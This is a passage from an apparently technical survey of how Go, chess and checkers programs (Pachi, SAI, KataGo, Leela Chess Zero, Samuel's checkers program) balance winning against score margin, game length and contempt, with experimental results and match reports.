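Dynamic komi recovered only about a quarter of the performance Pachi lost in lopsided positions. On three of the problems, Pachi never found the best move in the lopsided version, with or without dynamic komi. Dynamic komi also made Pachi play somewhat worse in the close versions. On one problem, Pachi's success rate fell from 100% to 84%, and every miss turned a won game into a lost one. Nakamura and Ishida conclude that dynamic komi is not an adequate solution.

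One likely reason is that the pretended komi has to be very accurate late in the game. If the best move wins by 18.5 points and the next best by 16.5, only the best move wins under a pretended komi of 17. Both moves win if it is 14 and both lose if it is 20, so in either case the search is back to choosing between them arbitrarily.

Nakamura and Ishida's own method makes the game exactly even without estimating the lead. They add a second board with the same position but the colours swapped, and sum the two scores, so Black's lead on one board cancels its deficit on the other. The second player could force a draw by copying every move on the opposite board, so the first move has to be on the original board and the second player may not copy it. After that, both sides play freely on either board.

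In two of the three lopsided positions where Pachi always failed, the method found the best move 83 and 99 times out of 100, but in the third it succeeded only once. It took about 7.5 times as long as ordinary libEGO for the same number of playouts. It was also much worse in close positions, finding the winning move at most 4 times in 100 in the close versions of three problems. Nakamura and Ishida suggest that some pairs of moves can't be ranked without knowing the rest of the board, which the mirrored copy cancels out. A program could perhaps use the method only when it is far ahead, but they didn't test this.

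### Using the score only to break ties

Go players have also proposed a more cautious approach, in which the program keeps its real objective and uses points only to choose between moves that are equally likely to win. In the Go forum thread *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame*, yamiyodare suggested training value networks at several komis. AlphaGo would then use a network trained at a harder komi to choose between moves that all appeared certain to win.

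Later in the thread, a player called uPWarrior proposed a rule that applies more often: take the higher-scoring move whenever the win probabilities differ by less than a small threshold, such as 0.01 percentage points. The extra points might also protect the program when it has misjudged a position. Exact win probabilities would already include that benefit, so choosing a move with a lower one would always reduce the chance of winning. But the program only estimates these probabilities, so a larger margin may be worth more than the estimates reflect.

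A small threshold keeps the known loss small. If the program gives up at most 0.01 percentage points per move, it loses no more than 1 percentage point over 100 moves. With a threshold of 0.5, it could lose up to 50, even though no single choice looks important. The actual loss would usually be much smaller, because the program wouldn't give up the full amount on every move.

Noise is a more serious problem. If the win probability is 99% and each of two moves gets 10,000 independent playouts, the difference between their measured win rates has a standard error of about 0.14 percentage points, 14 times the proposed threshold. A move whose true win probability is 0.2 percentage points lower would pass the test about 9% of the time. Reducing the standard error to 0.005 percentage points, half the threshold, would take about 8 million playouts per move.

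Tree search makes this worse because it gives unpromising moves few playouts. A move that really wins 95% of the time has a 36% chance of winning all of its first 20 playouts, and would then look tied with a certain win. If that move also has the highest score, the rule picks it. Requiring a minimum number of playouts before a move counts as tied would remove the worst of these errors.

In *One last rumination on dynamic komi*, a post to a computer Go mailing list, Stefan combined a tie-break with dynamic komi. The program first searches with the real komi. If the best two moves are too close to separate, it searches again with a pretend komi, considering only the moves that were close to the best. It keeps raising the komi until one move stands out. Stefan argued that this protects the real goal of winning, because points matter only among moves that tied for first in the ordinary search.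 However, if the first search wrongly counted a losing move as tied, the second can't correct the mistake.

That restriction makes Stefan's proposal safer than ordinary dynamic komi, under which a program can choose a greedy move that it would have rejected under the real komi. But neither he nor uPWarrior reported any test games. lightvector, a player in the forum thread, explained why programmers had spent so little effort on the problem. A program that gives away points loses the game only if it has also misjudged the position, and correcting the misjudgment prevents the loss just as well. Correcting misjudgments also makes the program stronger in close games, so lightvector thought it was a much better use of a programmer's time.

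## Programs that learn and value the margin

Pachi and CGI have to choose a pretended komi as the game goes on, and a poor choice can still make them gamble or play slack moves. SAI and KataGo, two Go programs described in 2019, depend less on that choice. SAI's network predicts how the win probability changes with each extra point, and its search can average over a range of pretended komi. KataGo's search keeps the real komi and adds a reward for points to the reward for winning.

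### SAI's win-probability curve

CGI's network has a separate output for each of 41 komi values. SAI's network needs only two outputs to cover every komi, because Morandin and colleagues assume that the win probability always follows the S-shaped curve described earlier, with x bonus points added to the lead m:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(m + x)))

A negative x is a penalty. The network estimates the steepness β and the lead on the board before komi, and the program then adds or subtracts the komi to get m.

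With a steepness of 0.3 and a lead of 20 points, the win probability is 99.75%, and losing a point lowers it by about 0.09 percentage points. Under a 20-point penalty, the win probability is 50%, and losing a point lowers it by 7.4 percentage points. The penalty makes the difference between a good move and a one-point mistake about 86 times as large.

A high β means the final score is nearly settled. At the end of a game a single point can decide the winner, and Morandin and colleagues put the highest meaningful value at about 10. A low β can also mean the network's score estimate is uncertain. In one 7 by 7 position, Black led by 3.5 points, but an unusual standoff between two groups made the score hard to judge. Thirteen SAI networks gave an average β of 0.57, and their estimates of the lead had a standard deviation of 6 points. Leela Zero's networks output only a win probability, and their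 estimates for that position ranged almost evenly from 0 to 100%.

Learning two numbers is harder than learning one when the label records only who won. A win probability of 90% could come from a 22-point lead with β at 0.1, or from a 2.2-point lead with β at 1, and distinguishing them requires games at more than one komi. A 10-point penalty, for example, would lower the win probability to 77% with the 22-point lead and almost to zero with the 2.2-point lead.

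SAI therefore gets some of its training data from branched games:

1. The program plays a game against itself from an empty board, with a komi drawn at random from the range the network considers competitive.
2. It picks a few positions from the finished game. On the 9 by 9 board, every position had a 2% chance.
3. It starts a new game from each of these positions, with the komi changed so that the network considers the position even.
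4. The network trains on both the original games and the branches. On the 9 by 9 board there were two complete games for every branch.

Without branching, Morandin and colleagues could not get accurate estimates of both numbers on the 7 by 7 board.

CGI's method of scoring each finished game under many komi takes less computation than branching, but Morandin and colleagues point out that it relies on both players learning to get every point they can. Branching only requires that the players try to win, because the changed komi makes every point matter again.

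### Averaging over a range of penalties

The curve allows SAI to search with any penalty without consulting the network again. It could simply use a penalty equal to its lead, but Morandin and colleagues designed a family of more cautious settings. Two numbers between 0 and 1, λ and μ, define a range of penalties, and μ is never larger than λ. The search then works as follows:

1. Calculate the win probability of the current position in the real game.
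2. Find the penalty that would bring this probability a fraction λ of the way to 50%, and do the same for μ.
3. For every position that the search reaches, average p(x) over all the penalties between those two.
4. Average these values over the playouts as usual.

In the example with a 20-point lead, a λ of 0.5 means a target halfway between 99.75% and 50%, or about 74.9%. Reaching it takes a penalty of 16.4 points, most of the lead, because the curve is so flat at the top. The settings that Morandin and colleagues tested include these:

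| λ | μ | Penalties in the average | Cost of losing one point (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 16.4 points | 1.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 to 20 points | 2.7 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 16.4 to 20 points | 7.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 20 points only | 7.4 |

With λ and μ both at 1, SAI always searches as if the game were even and tries to take every point. With μ at 0, the range includes the real game, so the average still gives some weight to winning it. The penalty never exceeds the estimated lead, whereas Pachi's best setting usually made it play as if it were slightly behind.

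SAI fixes the range at the current position and uses it throughout the search. Suppose the 20-point leader examines a line of play in which it blunders and falls 5 points behind. At the same steepness, its real win probability there is 18%. With the penalties of 0 to 20 points still applied, the average is only about 3%, so the search strongly rejects the blunder. If SAI chose a new range at that position, it would give itself a bonus of 0 to 5 points for being behind, and the average would rise to 33%. The new average would also depend only on the win probability in the real game, so SAI would lose the extra information in the curve.

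### Margins gained and wins lost

Morandin and colleagues first tested these settings on the 7 by 7 board. They had 13 SAI networks choose a move in each of five positions, 1,000 times at each of three values of λ. In three of the positions, a higher λ made the networks more likely to find the best move. In the other two, they already found it more than 90% of the time with λ at 0. In one of these two, White led by 14.5 points and would have won even by passing. A search that counts only wins would not favor the best move there, so the preference presumably came from the network's move probabilities.

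The 7 by 7 board is too small to show whether SAI can win by more against a weaker opponent. On the 9 by 9 board, three strong SAI networks played 400 games per setting, with 1,000 playouts per move. Their opponents included ordinary copies of themselves and a weaker SAI network, which Morandin and colleagues judged to be better than a strong amateur but below professional level. The extended version of the paper by Morandin and colleagues gives these average win rates when the setting was on for the whole game:

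| λ, μ | Equal opponent, as Black | Equal opponent, as White | Weaker opponent, as Black | Weaker opponent, as White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 30.0% | 69.2% | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| 0.5, 0 | 22.5% | 61.8% | 95.5% | 96.8% |
| 1, 0 | 11.5% | 57.3% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 1, 1 | 0.5% | 43.8% | 60.2% | 80.8% |

(White has the advantage because the komi was 7.5 and the networks considered 7 fair.)

Morandin and colleagues had expected two kinds of harm. A program that is ahead would choose riskier moves with a higher reward over solid ones, and one that is behind would give itself bonus points and so overestimate its chances. The much larger losses as Black suggest that the bonus points caused most of the harm, because Black starts slightly behind.

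The remedy was to use the setting only when SAI's win probability was above a threshold. With a threshold of 50%, SAI never gives itself a bonus. The next table shows the win rate and, after the comma, the average margin in the games that SAI won:

| λ, μ | Equal opponent, as Black | Equal opponent, as White | Weaker opponent, as Black | Weaker opponent, as White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 30.0%, 11.2 | 69.2%, 8.9 | 97.2%, 17.4 | 97.2%, 7.5 |
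| 0.5, 0 | 31.7%, 14.6 | 64.2%, 17.5 | 96.3%, 27.2 | 97.7%, 17.7 |
| 1, 0 | 29.3%, 16.3 | 60.8%, 18.7 | 96.2%, 34.8 | 95.5%, 24.2 |
| 1, 0.5 | 26.8%, 15.9 | 52.5%, 22.4 | 91.3%, 41.0 | 90.7%, 36.2 |

With the mildest setting, SAI gained about 10 points per win against the weaker opponent, with no detectable loss in win rate. As White against an equal opponent, it gained 8.6 points but won 5 percentage points fewer games. Raising the threshold to 70% reduced that loss to 3 percentage points, which could be chance, and SAI still gained 7.6 points. The strongest setting substantially lowered the win rate in every matchup, including by almost 17 percentage points as White against an equal opponent.

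The margins cover only the games that SAI won, so a setting that turned narrow wins into losses would raise the average even if SAI won no game by more points. This effect can explain little of the increase. White won 16.7 fewer games per 100, and even if all of those had been half-point wins, removing them would have raised the average margin from 8.9 points to only about 11.6. The actual average was 22.4. A more serious limitation is that many games ended in resignation, so Morandin and colleagues used SAI's own estimate of the final score. An expert player checked this method on only 20 games.

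In the earlier comparison, SAI with λ at 1 and μ at 0 played fewer slack moves than Leela Zero, but Leela Zero won 359 of the 400 games between them. Playing fewer slack moves therefore doesn't mean that SAI was the stronger player. These results also don't show how much the setting weakened SAI, because the two programs had different networks.

The bonus points sometimes helped when SAI was far behind a weaker opponent. In the hardest handicap games, where the opponent started with two stones, two of the strong networks won less than 5% of the time with λ at 0, but 12.0% and 22.5% with λ at 0.5. The third network did no better, and the effect in easier handicap games was inconsistent. Such a bonus may keep a program playing solidly until its opponent makes a mistake, but these results are too uneven to show that it generally does.

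Morandin and colleagues mostly trained SAI with μ at 0 and λ at 0 or 0.1, because higher values seemed to harm its performance. SAI therefore learned mainly from games played to win, and the search led it to play for larger margins.

### KataGo's score utility

Wu gave KataGo a score utility during both training and play. For a final margin of x, the total utility is

u(x) = sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/b)

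The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second is the score utility, where c is its weight, b is the width of the board, and x₀ is the margin at which an extra point is worth the most. In the 2019 training run, c started at 0.5 and fell to 0.4 after two days. Wu added the second term to make KataGo more useful for handicap games and for people analyzing their own games. He doesn't claim that it makes the program stronger in even games.

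The slope of the curve at its centre is (2c/π)/b. When c is 0.5 on a full-size board, the slope is 0.0168 per point. One percentage point of win probability is worth 0.02, so a point on the board is worth about 0.84 percentage points of win probability, or 0.67 when c is 0.4.

If x₀ always stayed at zero, this value would shrink as KataGo pulled ahead. Before each search, KataGo therefore sets x₀ to its network's expected margin for the current position, which moves the steepest part of the curve to the scores that are most likely:

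| Expected margin | Value of a point if x₀ = 0 | Value of a point after recentring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| 30 | 0.24 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

The values are in percentage points of win probability, with c = 0.5. With a 30-point lead, recentring makes an extra point worth about 3.5 times as much as it would be without recentring.

These are upper limits, because the final margin is uncertain when KataGo evaluates an unfinished game. Its network outputs an expected margin and a standard deviation, and the search averages the score utility over a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation. To save time, it looks up the average in a precomputed table. The value of a point at the centre falls from 0.84 percentage points to about 0.70 with a standard deviation of 10 points, and to about 0.54 with a standard deviation of 20.

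In the earlier bell-curve example, with a standard deviation of 10, a one-point mistake in a level game lowers the win probability by 4.0 percentage points, and the score utility adds a penalty equivalent to another 0.7. With a 25-point lead, the same mistake lowers the win probability by only 0.2 percentage points, but the score utility still adds 0.7. KataGo therefore plays mainly to win while the game is close and mainly for points once it is decided.

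### What KataGo will risk for more points

A reward for points can also lead a program to gamble when it is ahead. The score utility limits this because it levels off. In the example from the discussion of reward shaping, option A wins by 5 points 90% of the time and otherwise loses by 5, while option B wins by 40 points 75% of the time and otherwise loses by 10.

| Objective | Option A | Option B |
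|---|---|---|
| Win or loss only | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Win or loss plus 0.0168 for every point | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| KataGo's utility, with c = 0.5 and x₀ = 4 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

A point at the centre is worth the same under the straight-line reward and KataGo's curve. The gamble has the higher expected reward under the straight line, but the safer option does under the curve, because most of the extra 35 points in a big win lie on the curve's flatter part, where each point adds less reward.

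The limit is still fairly generous. Suppose KataGo leads by 30 points and can either keep that lead with certainty or take a gamble that would win by 60 if it worked and lose by 10 if it failed. With c at 0.5, the 30 extra points would add 0.32 to the utility, as much as 16 percentage points of win probability. KataGo would take the gamble if the risk of failure were below about 12%, or 10% with c at 0.4. A program that counted only wins would always refuse it. Such clear choices are probably rare, but they show that the score utility does more than break ties.

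Recentring is safer than a pretended komi because it moves only the score term. The first term still changes from −1 to +1 at the real boundary between losing and winning. In an earlier example, a program with an 8.5-point win gambled because a pretended komi of 10 made its quiet move count as a loss. The gamble won by 12.5 points 30% of the time and otherwise lost by 3.5. If x₀ is 8.5 and c is 0.5, the quiet move has a utility of 1.00 and the gamble −0.51, so KataGo would play the quiet move.

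### Predicting the score and valuing it

KataGo's score utility requires its network to predict the score as well as the winner. The network learns to do this from labels that record who owns each point of the board at the end of the game and what the final margin is. It predicts the margin by giving a probability to every possible score. One part of the training loss favors a high probability on the exact result, and another favors putting most of the probability near it.

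To test whether these predictions help the network learn, Wu repeated the first two days of training without them and compared the resulting program with the main version at the same amount of computing. It reached 1,139 Elo, 190 points below the main version's 1,329, which corresponds to winning about 25% of games between the two. Training without the predictions also took about 1.65 times as long to reach a given level. Of the six components that Wu removed in separate runs, this one made the largest difference.

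He attributes this to how little a win-or-loss label shows about what went wrong. If the network misjudges one corner and the program loses, the label doesn't identify the corner, but the record of who owned each point does. The network can therefore correct the error from fewer games.

This experiment measures the benefit of predicting ownership and score, not the benefit of playing to win by more. A program could make these predictions while its search counted only wins. To measure the effect of the score utility, Wu would have had to keep the predictions and set c to zero, and he reports no such run. SAI's results suggest that valuing the margin can make a program win less often against equal opponents. But SAI's settings change the win probability itself and KataGo's don't, so the size of the effect in SAI can't be assumed for KataGo.

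### Why KataGo's training games have no resignations

Wu has KataGo play its training games to the end partly because a resigned game provides no ownership or score labels. Resignation can also mislabel a game that the losing side could still have won, so the developers would have to keep checking how often that happens. With a score utility, the program can also learn from moves that can no longer change the winner.

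To keep the cost down, KataGo spends less effort on these endings. If the losing side's win probability has been below 5% for five turns in a row, the program reduces the size of its search. In the main part of the 2019 run, a full search had 1,000 playouts and a small one had 200, and the limit moved toward 200 as the win probability approached zero. The program also kept fewer of these positions for training, down to about one in ten. (Wu's printed formulas for the two reductions conflict, so their direction here follows his explanation of their purpose.)

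KataGo therefore gets some practice playing for points after a game is decided, but those positions count less in training than close ones.

KataGo adjusted the komi to make the game fair in 90% of its handicap training games, so White had to play from behind without compensation in only about one training game in 200.

### KataGo against an exact solver

The study by Husna and Müller measures how accurately KataGo judges endgames. It can't show whether the score utility works or how KataGo behaves with points to spare, because White could win these puzzles only by half a point. Against perfect play, every winning move led to the same final score, so the score utility gave KataGo no reason to prefer the most valuable one. KataGo often missed that move, and Husna and Müller suggest that it focuses more on finding any win, but they don't report the weight that it gave to the score.

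The results are still relevant to a program that values points, because it must judge accurately what each move is worth. Husna and Müller used KataGo version 1.12.4 with a strong network and a weak one. On the 22 original puzzles, the strong network found a winning move 58.2% of the time without search and 73.6% with 100 playouts. The weak network's rates were 40% and 43.6%.

More search did not reliably fix the remaining errors. When Husna and Müller raised the limit in steps to 102,400 playouts, the strong network's success rate rose and then began to fall. In one puzzle, KataGo never settled on the only winning move. After 25,600 playouts, it was devoting nearly all of its search to a losing move and gave every move less than a 40% chance of winning. In another, it found a winning move after about 1,600 playouts but later switched to a losing one. It gave several losing moves a high win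 probability, so it could not distinguish them from the winning ones.

The score utility can't correct such mistakes, because it relies on the same network. When KataGo is far ahead, it loses a point or two by misjudging an endgame, but in these puzzles the misjudgment lost it the game.

### Shin Jin-seo's two-stone match

In July 2026, KataGo played three handicap games in Seoul against Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player. KataGo had to play from behind because Shin started each game with two stones on the board, an advantage worth about 18 points. Shin won the match 2–1.

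KataGo won the first game when Shin resigned after 245 moves, 28.8 points behind. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that the program's second move was an unusual approach to one of Shin's corners. Shin thought the move might have lost about a point, but said it made a month of preparation useless.

Shin won the second game by 4.5 points. He played a memorized opening sequence of more than 50 moves, which settled a quarter of the board and left KataGo fewer chances to complicate the game. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that he had planned to avoid fighting, but later cut a large group of KataGo's stones in two and secured his advantage in the fight that followed. He won the third game by 11.5 points, and his estimated chance of winning never fell below 95%.

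After the match, Shin told The Korea Times that the program seemed "too perfect" and that "even when it is behind, it doesn't take desperate risks." This is consistent with the score utility. Suppose KataGo is 18 points behind, with x₀ at −18 and c at 0.5. A solid move has a 1% chance of winning by 1 point and otherwise loses by 18, while a desperate move has a 4% chance of winning by 1 point and otherwise loses by 40. A program that counted only wins would choose the desperate move. KataGo's utility is −0.98 for the solid move and −1.17 for the desperate one, so it would play the solid move and probably lose by less.

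But the remark is one player's impression of three games, and Shin had described the program differently two days earlier. According to International Business Times Australia's *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*, he said after the second game that KataGo's aggressive play had briefly made him think he might lose. A program without a score utility might also avoid desperate moves, because its search assumes strong replies and so places little value on a trap that a good opponent would refute. Shin said he still couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones.

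KataGo's settings could help decide between these explanations, but the match reports describe only its time limit and hardware. The Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) says that KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. Shin had five hours per game, then 30 seconds per move. Korea JoongAng Daily says that KataGo reportedly searched 26,000 variations in its 20 seconds. DoNews' *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分* says that KataGo ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, though the outlet labels its text as machine-generated.

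None of these reports gives the network, the weight on the score or any special handicap setting. The weight is adjustable, so KataGo may not have used the example's value of 0.5 against Shin. To find out whether the score utility made KataGo cautious, someone would have to replay positions from the match with and without it, using the same network and search.

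## Making the program finish a won game

A Go program that gives away points when ahead still finishes the game, because the board fills up. In chess and checkers, pieces can move back and forth, so a program that rates many moves as winning can keep choosing among them without winning. These games have no score margin, so a score utility like KataGo's can't help. Programmers have instead made quick wins worth more than slow ones, or made draws worth less.

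### Samuel's sense of direction

Arthur Samuel, a researcher at IBM, ran into this problem in the 1950s with a checkers program that learned from experience. By 1959 its memory tape held about 53,000 positions, each with a score from an earlier search. When a new search reached one of these positions, the program used the stored score, which effectively made the search deeper.

The trouble came in endings such as two kings against one, which the stronger side wins from almost any position. Once the program had stored these positions as wins, every path it examined led to a winning score. Perhaps only one move led directly to the win and the rest wasted time, but the program couldn't tell them apart.

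Samuel addressed this by slightly shrinking the size of a score, positive or negative, each time the search passed it back by one ply (a single move by one player). Suppose a win is worth 100, a loss is worth −100, and the size shrinks by 1 per ply. A win in 5 plies then scores 95 and a win in 11 plies scores 89, so the program chooses the faster win. A loss in 5 plies scores −95 and a loss in 11 scores −89, so a losing program chooses the slower loss. If Samuel had instead subtracted a point per ply from every score, the 5-ply loss would have scored −105 and the 11-ply loss −111, and the program would have chosen the faster loss.

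He called this giving the program a sense of direction and wrote that several early attempts at machine learning had failed because they lacked it.

If a program reduces the scores of slower wins and has the exact distance to the win, its best move and any reply always bring the win at least two plies closer. The reductions barely weaken its play against an equal opponent, provided they are too small to outweigh a real difference between two positions.

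### Wandering in won endgames

Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) is an open-source chess engine based on AlphaZero and is separate from the Go program Leela Zero. It became known for "trolling" in endgames, moving its pieces in a won position without getting closer to checkmate. Its search averages the expected result Q, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Q is the same for a win in 10 moves as for a win in 100.

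A contributor to the forum thread *Lc0 ... the GOOD and the BAD* identified this as the cause and proposed a tiny bonus for shorter wins, perhaps a thousandth of a point. Much like Samuel's remedy, the bonus would lead the program to pick the quickest of several equally winning moves without noticeably affecting its other choices.

Chess limits the wandering with a rule that lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. A program that detects that the limit is near can push a pawn to restart the count and then wander again, so it usually still wins. But if it has already wasted 35 moves and needs 20 accurate ones to force the next useful capture, the opponent can claim a draw first.

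Even with perfect knowledge of the endgame, a program may fail to finish a won game. Chess engines can consult tablebases, files that give the correct result of every position with only a few pieces left, but the result alone doesn't distinguish one winning move from another. Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters* describes an optional setting that restricts the engine to the winning moves with the shortest distance to the next capture or pawn move. Captures and pawn moves can't be undone, so a program that keeps making them must eventually finish the game. It may not take the fastest route to checkmate, since it might give up a piece just to bring about a capture sooner, but every permitted move still wins.

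### Predicting the moves left

Tablebases cover only positions with few pieces. For other positions, Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) introduced the moves-left head, an extra network output that predicts how long the game will last. *Road to Perfection* (Haque, 2021) describes this prediction as the number of plies remaining. The developers hoped the search would use it to win in fewer moves and so reduce "shuffling". If the training games also contained less shuffling, the network might learn better habits even when the search did not use the prediction.

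With the current default settings, the search uses the prediction like this:

1. Check whether Q is above 0.8 or below −0.8. If it is in between, ignore the predicted length.
2. Estimate how much a move would shorten or lengthen the game.
3. Multiply that difference by a constant, called the slope, and limit the result to 0.03.
4. Multiply again by 1.65|Q| − 0.65Q², which equals 1 when the result is certain.
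5. Add the bonus to the move's value, favouring shorter games when winning and longer ones when losing.

A Q of 0.8 corresponds to an expected score of 90%, counting a draw as half a win. The largest bonus, 0.03, equals 1.5 percentage points of expected score. Suppose one move has an expected score of 99% and leaves the predicted length unchanged. Leela might instead choose a move that leads to a much shorter game if its expected score is 98%, but not if it is 97%.

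For a while the moves-left feature did nothing by default. The release notes in Leela Chess Zero's *LeelaChessZero/lc0 v0.26.0-rc1* give a threshold of 1.0, which Q can never exceed, so users had to lower it. According to Chess Engines Diary (2021), version 0.28 changed the default moves-left settings. Leela Chess Zero's *LeelaChessZero/lc0 v0.30.0-rc2* notes that version 0.30 replaced the sudden switch at the threshold with a smooth transition.

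There is little evidence that the feature works. In Hamster's 2021 forum thread *Lc0 Game Length*, Brian Richardson wrote that it "does not appear to add playing strength" but tends to reduce the trolling. He gave no measurements of game length or Elo, and neither did the developers when they announced the feature. We would expect no gain in strength if Leela was already winning nearly all of these games, but slowly.

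The bonus could slightly lower the program's expected score against an equal opponent. Leela's developers evidently accepted some risk in the superfinal of season 21 of the Top Chess Engine Championship, for which the Leela Chess Zero project lists a maximum bonus of 0.1, or 5 percentage points of expected score. With the slope they used, a move that shortened the game by about 11 plies would receive the full bonus. Leela scored 7 wins, 74 draws and 19 losses against Stockfish, the leading conventional engine, but a single match with one group of settings can't show whether the larger bonus helped or hurt.

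Unlike an exact distance, the predicted distance also doesn't guarantee that the program gets closer to winning. If the network predicts a win in 40 plies before every move, the program can keep choosing the move with the shortest predicted distance and never win. This can happen in a fortress, a position that the defender can hold despite being far behind in material.

### Discounting late wins

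A designer can also build a preference for faster wins into the training goal by discounting. With a discount factor γ, a win n moves away is worth γⁿ. When γ is close to 1, this is nearly the same as Samuel's remedy, since each move of delay reduces the win's value by a fraction 1 − γ. Unlike potential-based shaping, discounting changes the goal by design.

Suppose a program can either win for certain in 100 moves or take an even chance of winning or losing within 10 moves, and a loss is worth zero.

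| γ | Sure win in 100 moves | Even chance of winning in 10 | Lowest chance of a 10-move win it would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 40% |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 91% |
| 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 99% |

With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, the program will give up a certain win for a 50% chance of winning 90 moves sooner. But with Leela's bonus, it would never accept more than a few percentage points of added risk, however many moves that saved.

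The reward for a loss also matters. If a loss is worth −1, an even chance of a quick win is worth 0 and the program chooses the slow win. It still takes the gamble once the chance of a quick win rises above 70%, so the penalty only reduces the problem. A negative reward also gives a losing program an incentive to hold out, because a later loss is penalized less. If losses are worth zero, their timing doesn't affect its reward.

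Moving γ closer to 1 makes these gambles rarer, but it also weakens the preference for speed. With γ at 0.99, winning in 9 moves instead of 10 adds 0.009 to the value. With γ at 0.9999, it adds only 0.0001, which may be smaller than the errors in the network's estimates. The program could then go back to wandering. Even at 0.99, the incentive is weak when the win is far away, because shortening a 300-move win by one move adds just 0.0005.

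Discounting also affects level games, not only won ones, because it has no threshold that limits it to games the program is winning. Suppose that, against an equal opponent, one plan wins 60% of the time after 60 moves and another wins 55% of the time after 30. With γ at 0.99 and losses worth zero, the slow plan is worth 0.33 and the fast one 0.41. The program picks the fast plan, giving up 5 percentage points of win probability to finish sooner.

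### Contempt

A program can also fail to finish a won game by letting it end in a draw. Engines normally value a draw halfway between a win and a loss, which is right against an equal opponent. A setting called contempt lowers that value, so a stronger engine avoids simple exchanges and repetitions and keeps playing for a win.

Suppose an engine is slightly ahead and can choose between a quiet move and a sharp one. These chances are invented:

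| | Quiet move | Sharp move |
|---|---|---|
| Win / draw / loss | 30% / 65% / 5% | 40% / 40% / 20% |
| Value if a draw is worth 0 | +0.25 | +0.20 |
| Value if a draw is worth −0.5 | −0.08 | 0.00 |

Adding contempt to normal scoring makes the engine play the sharp move instead of the quiet one. If the opponent is equally strong and the chances are accurate, this lowers the engine's expected score from 62.5% to 60%. Against a weaker opponent, the sharp move might win far more than 40% of the time, and the quiet move would waste the engine's greater strength.

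Leela Chess Zero's developers added an adjustable draw value in March 2020, but it had little effect on the openings Leela chose. *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (Leela Chess Zero, 2023) describes a different method, which adjusts the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. Leela's network has predicted these separately since 2019. The user enters Leela's rating and how many Elo points stronger it is than its opponent, and the search converts the network's predictions into the probabilities expected for two such players. A position that would be balanced between equal players is then evaluated as favourable to Leela, especially if it is complicated enough for the weaker player to go wrong.

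In *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler*, grandmaster Matthew Sadler gives the example of preparing openings with White against someone rated 400 points lower. The larger the rating gap, the sharper the lines Leela looks for.

The developers warn that stronger settings gradually lead to "overplay", and they advise raising the moves-left threshold to 0.9 or 0.95 when using extreme contempt. They don't give the reason, but contempt raises Leela's estimate of its own chances, so a lower threshold could make it start hurrying before the game is really won.

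Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* compares contempt to betting on an opponent's weaknesses in rock-paper-scissors. A player who picks each option at random with equal probability can't be exploited, but gains nothing from an opponent's bad habits. Against someone who plays rock half the time and the other two a quarter each, always playing paper wins 50% of rounds and loses 25%, but it loses every round if the opponent notices and switches to scissors.

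### Playing without a queen

Contempt is most useful in odds chess, a handicap game in which the stronger player starts without a piece. An engine that assumes perfect replies evaluates nearly every move as losing from the start, so it has little basis for choosing between them. For knight odds, the 2023 post suggests treating Leela as a 2,700-rated player facing someone 250 points weaker.

The developers then trained special networks for odds games. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (2024) describes training games in which Leela played with contempt against an engine that imitated strong human play. The network for queen odds came to rate the starting position, with its own queen missing, as completely equal. Like dynamic komi in Go, this makes a lopsided game look close, but the change is permanent. According to the *LeelaQueenOdds* documentation, the network is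 unlikely to work properly in normal chess.

More searching could make even these specialized versions play worse. As the number of playouts grows, ordinary search concentrates on the opponent's best replies, and the engine returns to the style of normal chess. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, reports that queen-odds play peaked at about 800 positions searched per move. His remedy keeps the imagined opponent weak:

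1. When it is the program's own turn in the search tree, search as usual.
2. When it is the opponent's turn, search as usual for a small number of visits.
3. After that, freeze the share of visits that each reply has received, and pick all later replies at random in those proportions.

Suppose a trap gives the program a 10% chance of winning if the opponent finds the correct reply and an 80% chance if the opponent makes a natural mistake. Search-contempt freezes each reply's share of the visits. If it does so after 10 visits, with 6 to the correct reply and 4 to the mistake, the trap averages 38% from then on. A long ordinary search might send 95% of its playouts to the correct reply, which lowers the average to 13.5%. If the alternative is a quiet move with a 20% chance of winning, search-contempt chooses the trap and ordinary search chooses the quiet move.

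Kierulf blamed similar averaging for AlphaGo's weak threats in its fourth game against Lee Sedol. Such averaging is a flaw against an opponent who sees how to refute a threat, but an advantage against one who may miss the refutation.

Joshi compared the two methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search wins | Search-contempt wins |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
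| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% |
| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% |

He also reports a gain of about 150 Elo against people online. The comparison with a fixed opponent is clearer evidence, because only the search method differs between the two columns.

Search-contempt has a drawback when it plays itself in normal chess. In one level position, ordinary search kept the game even with a rook move. Search-contempt, which froze the replies after five visits, pushed a pawn because the network rated the result as roughly equal. A deeper search rated the resulting position at −0.82, an expected score of 9%. Across 100-game samples, ordinary search produced mostly draws, while search-contempt with a limit of one visit produced more than 2.5 decisive games for every draw. Joshi attributes this to weaker play, since moves that work well against a weak opponent can be objectively bad.

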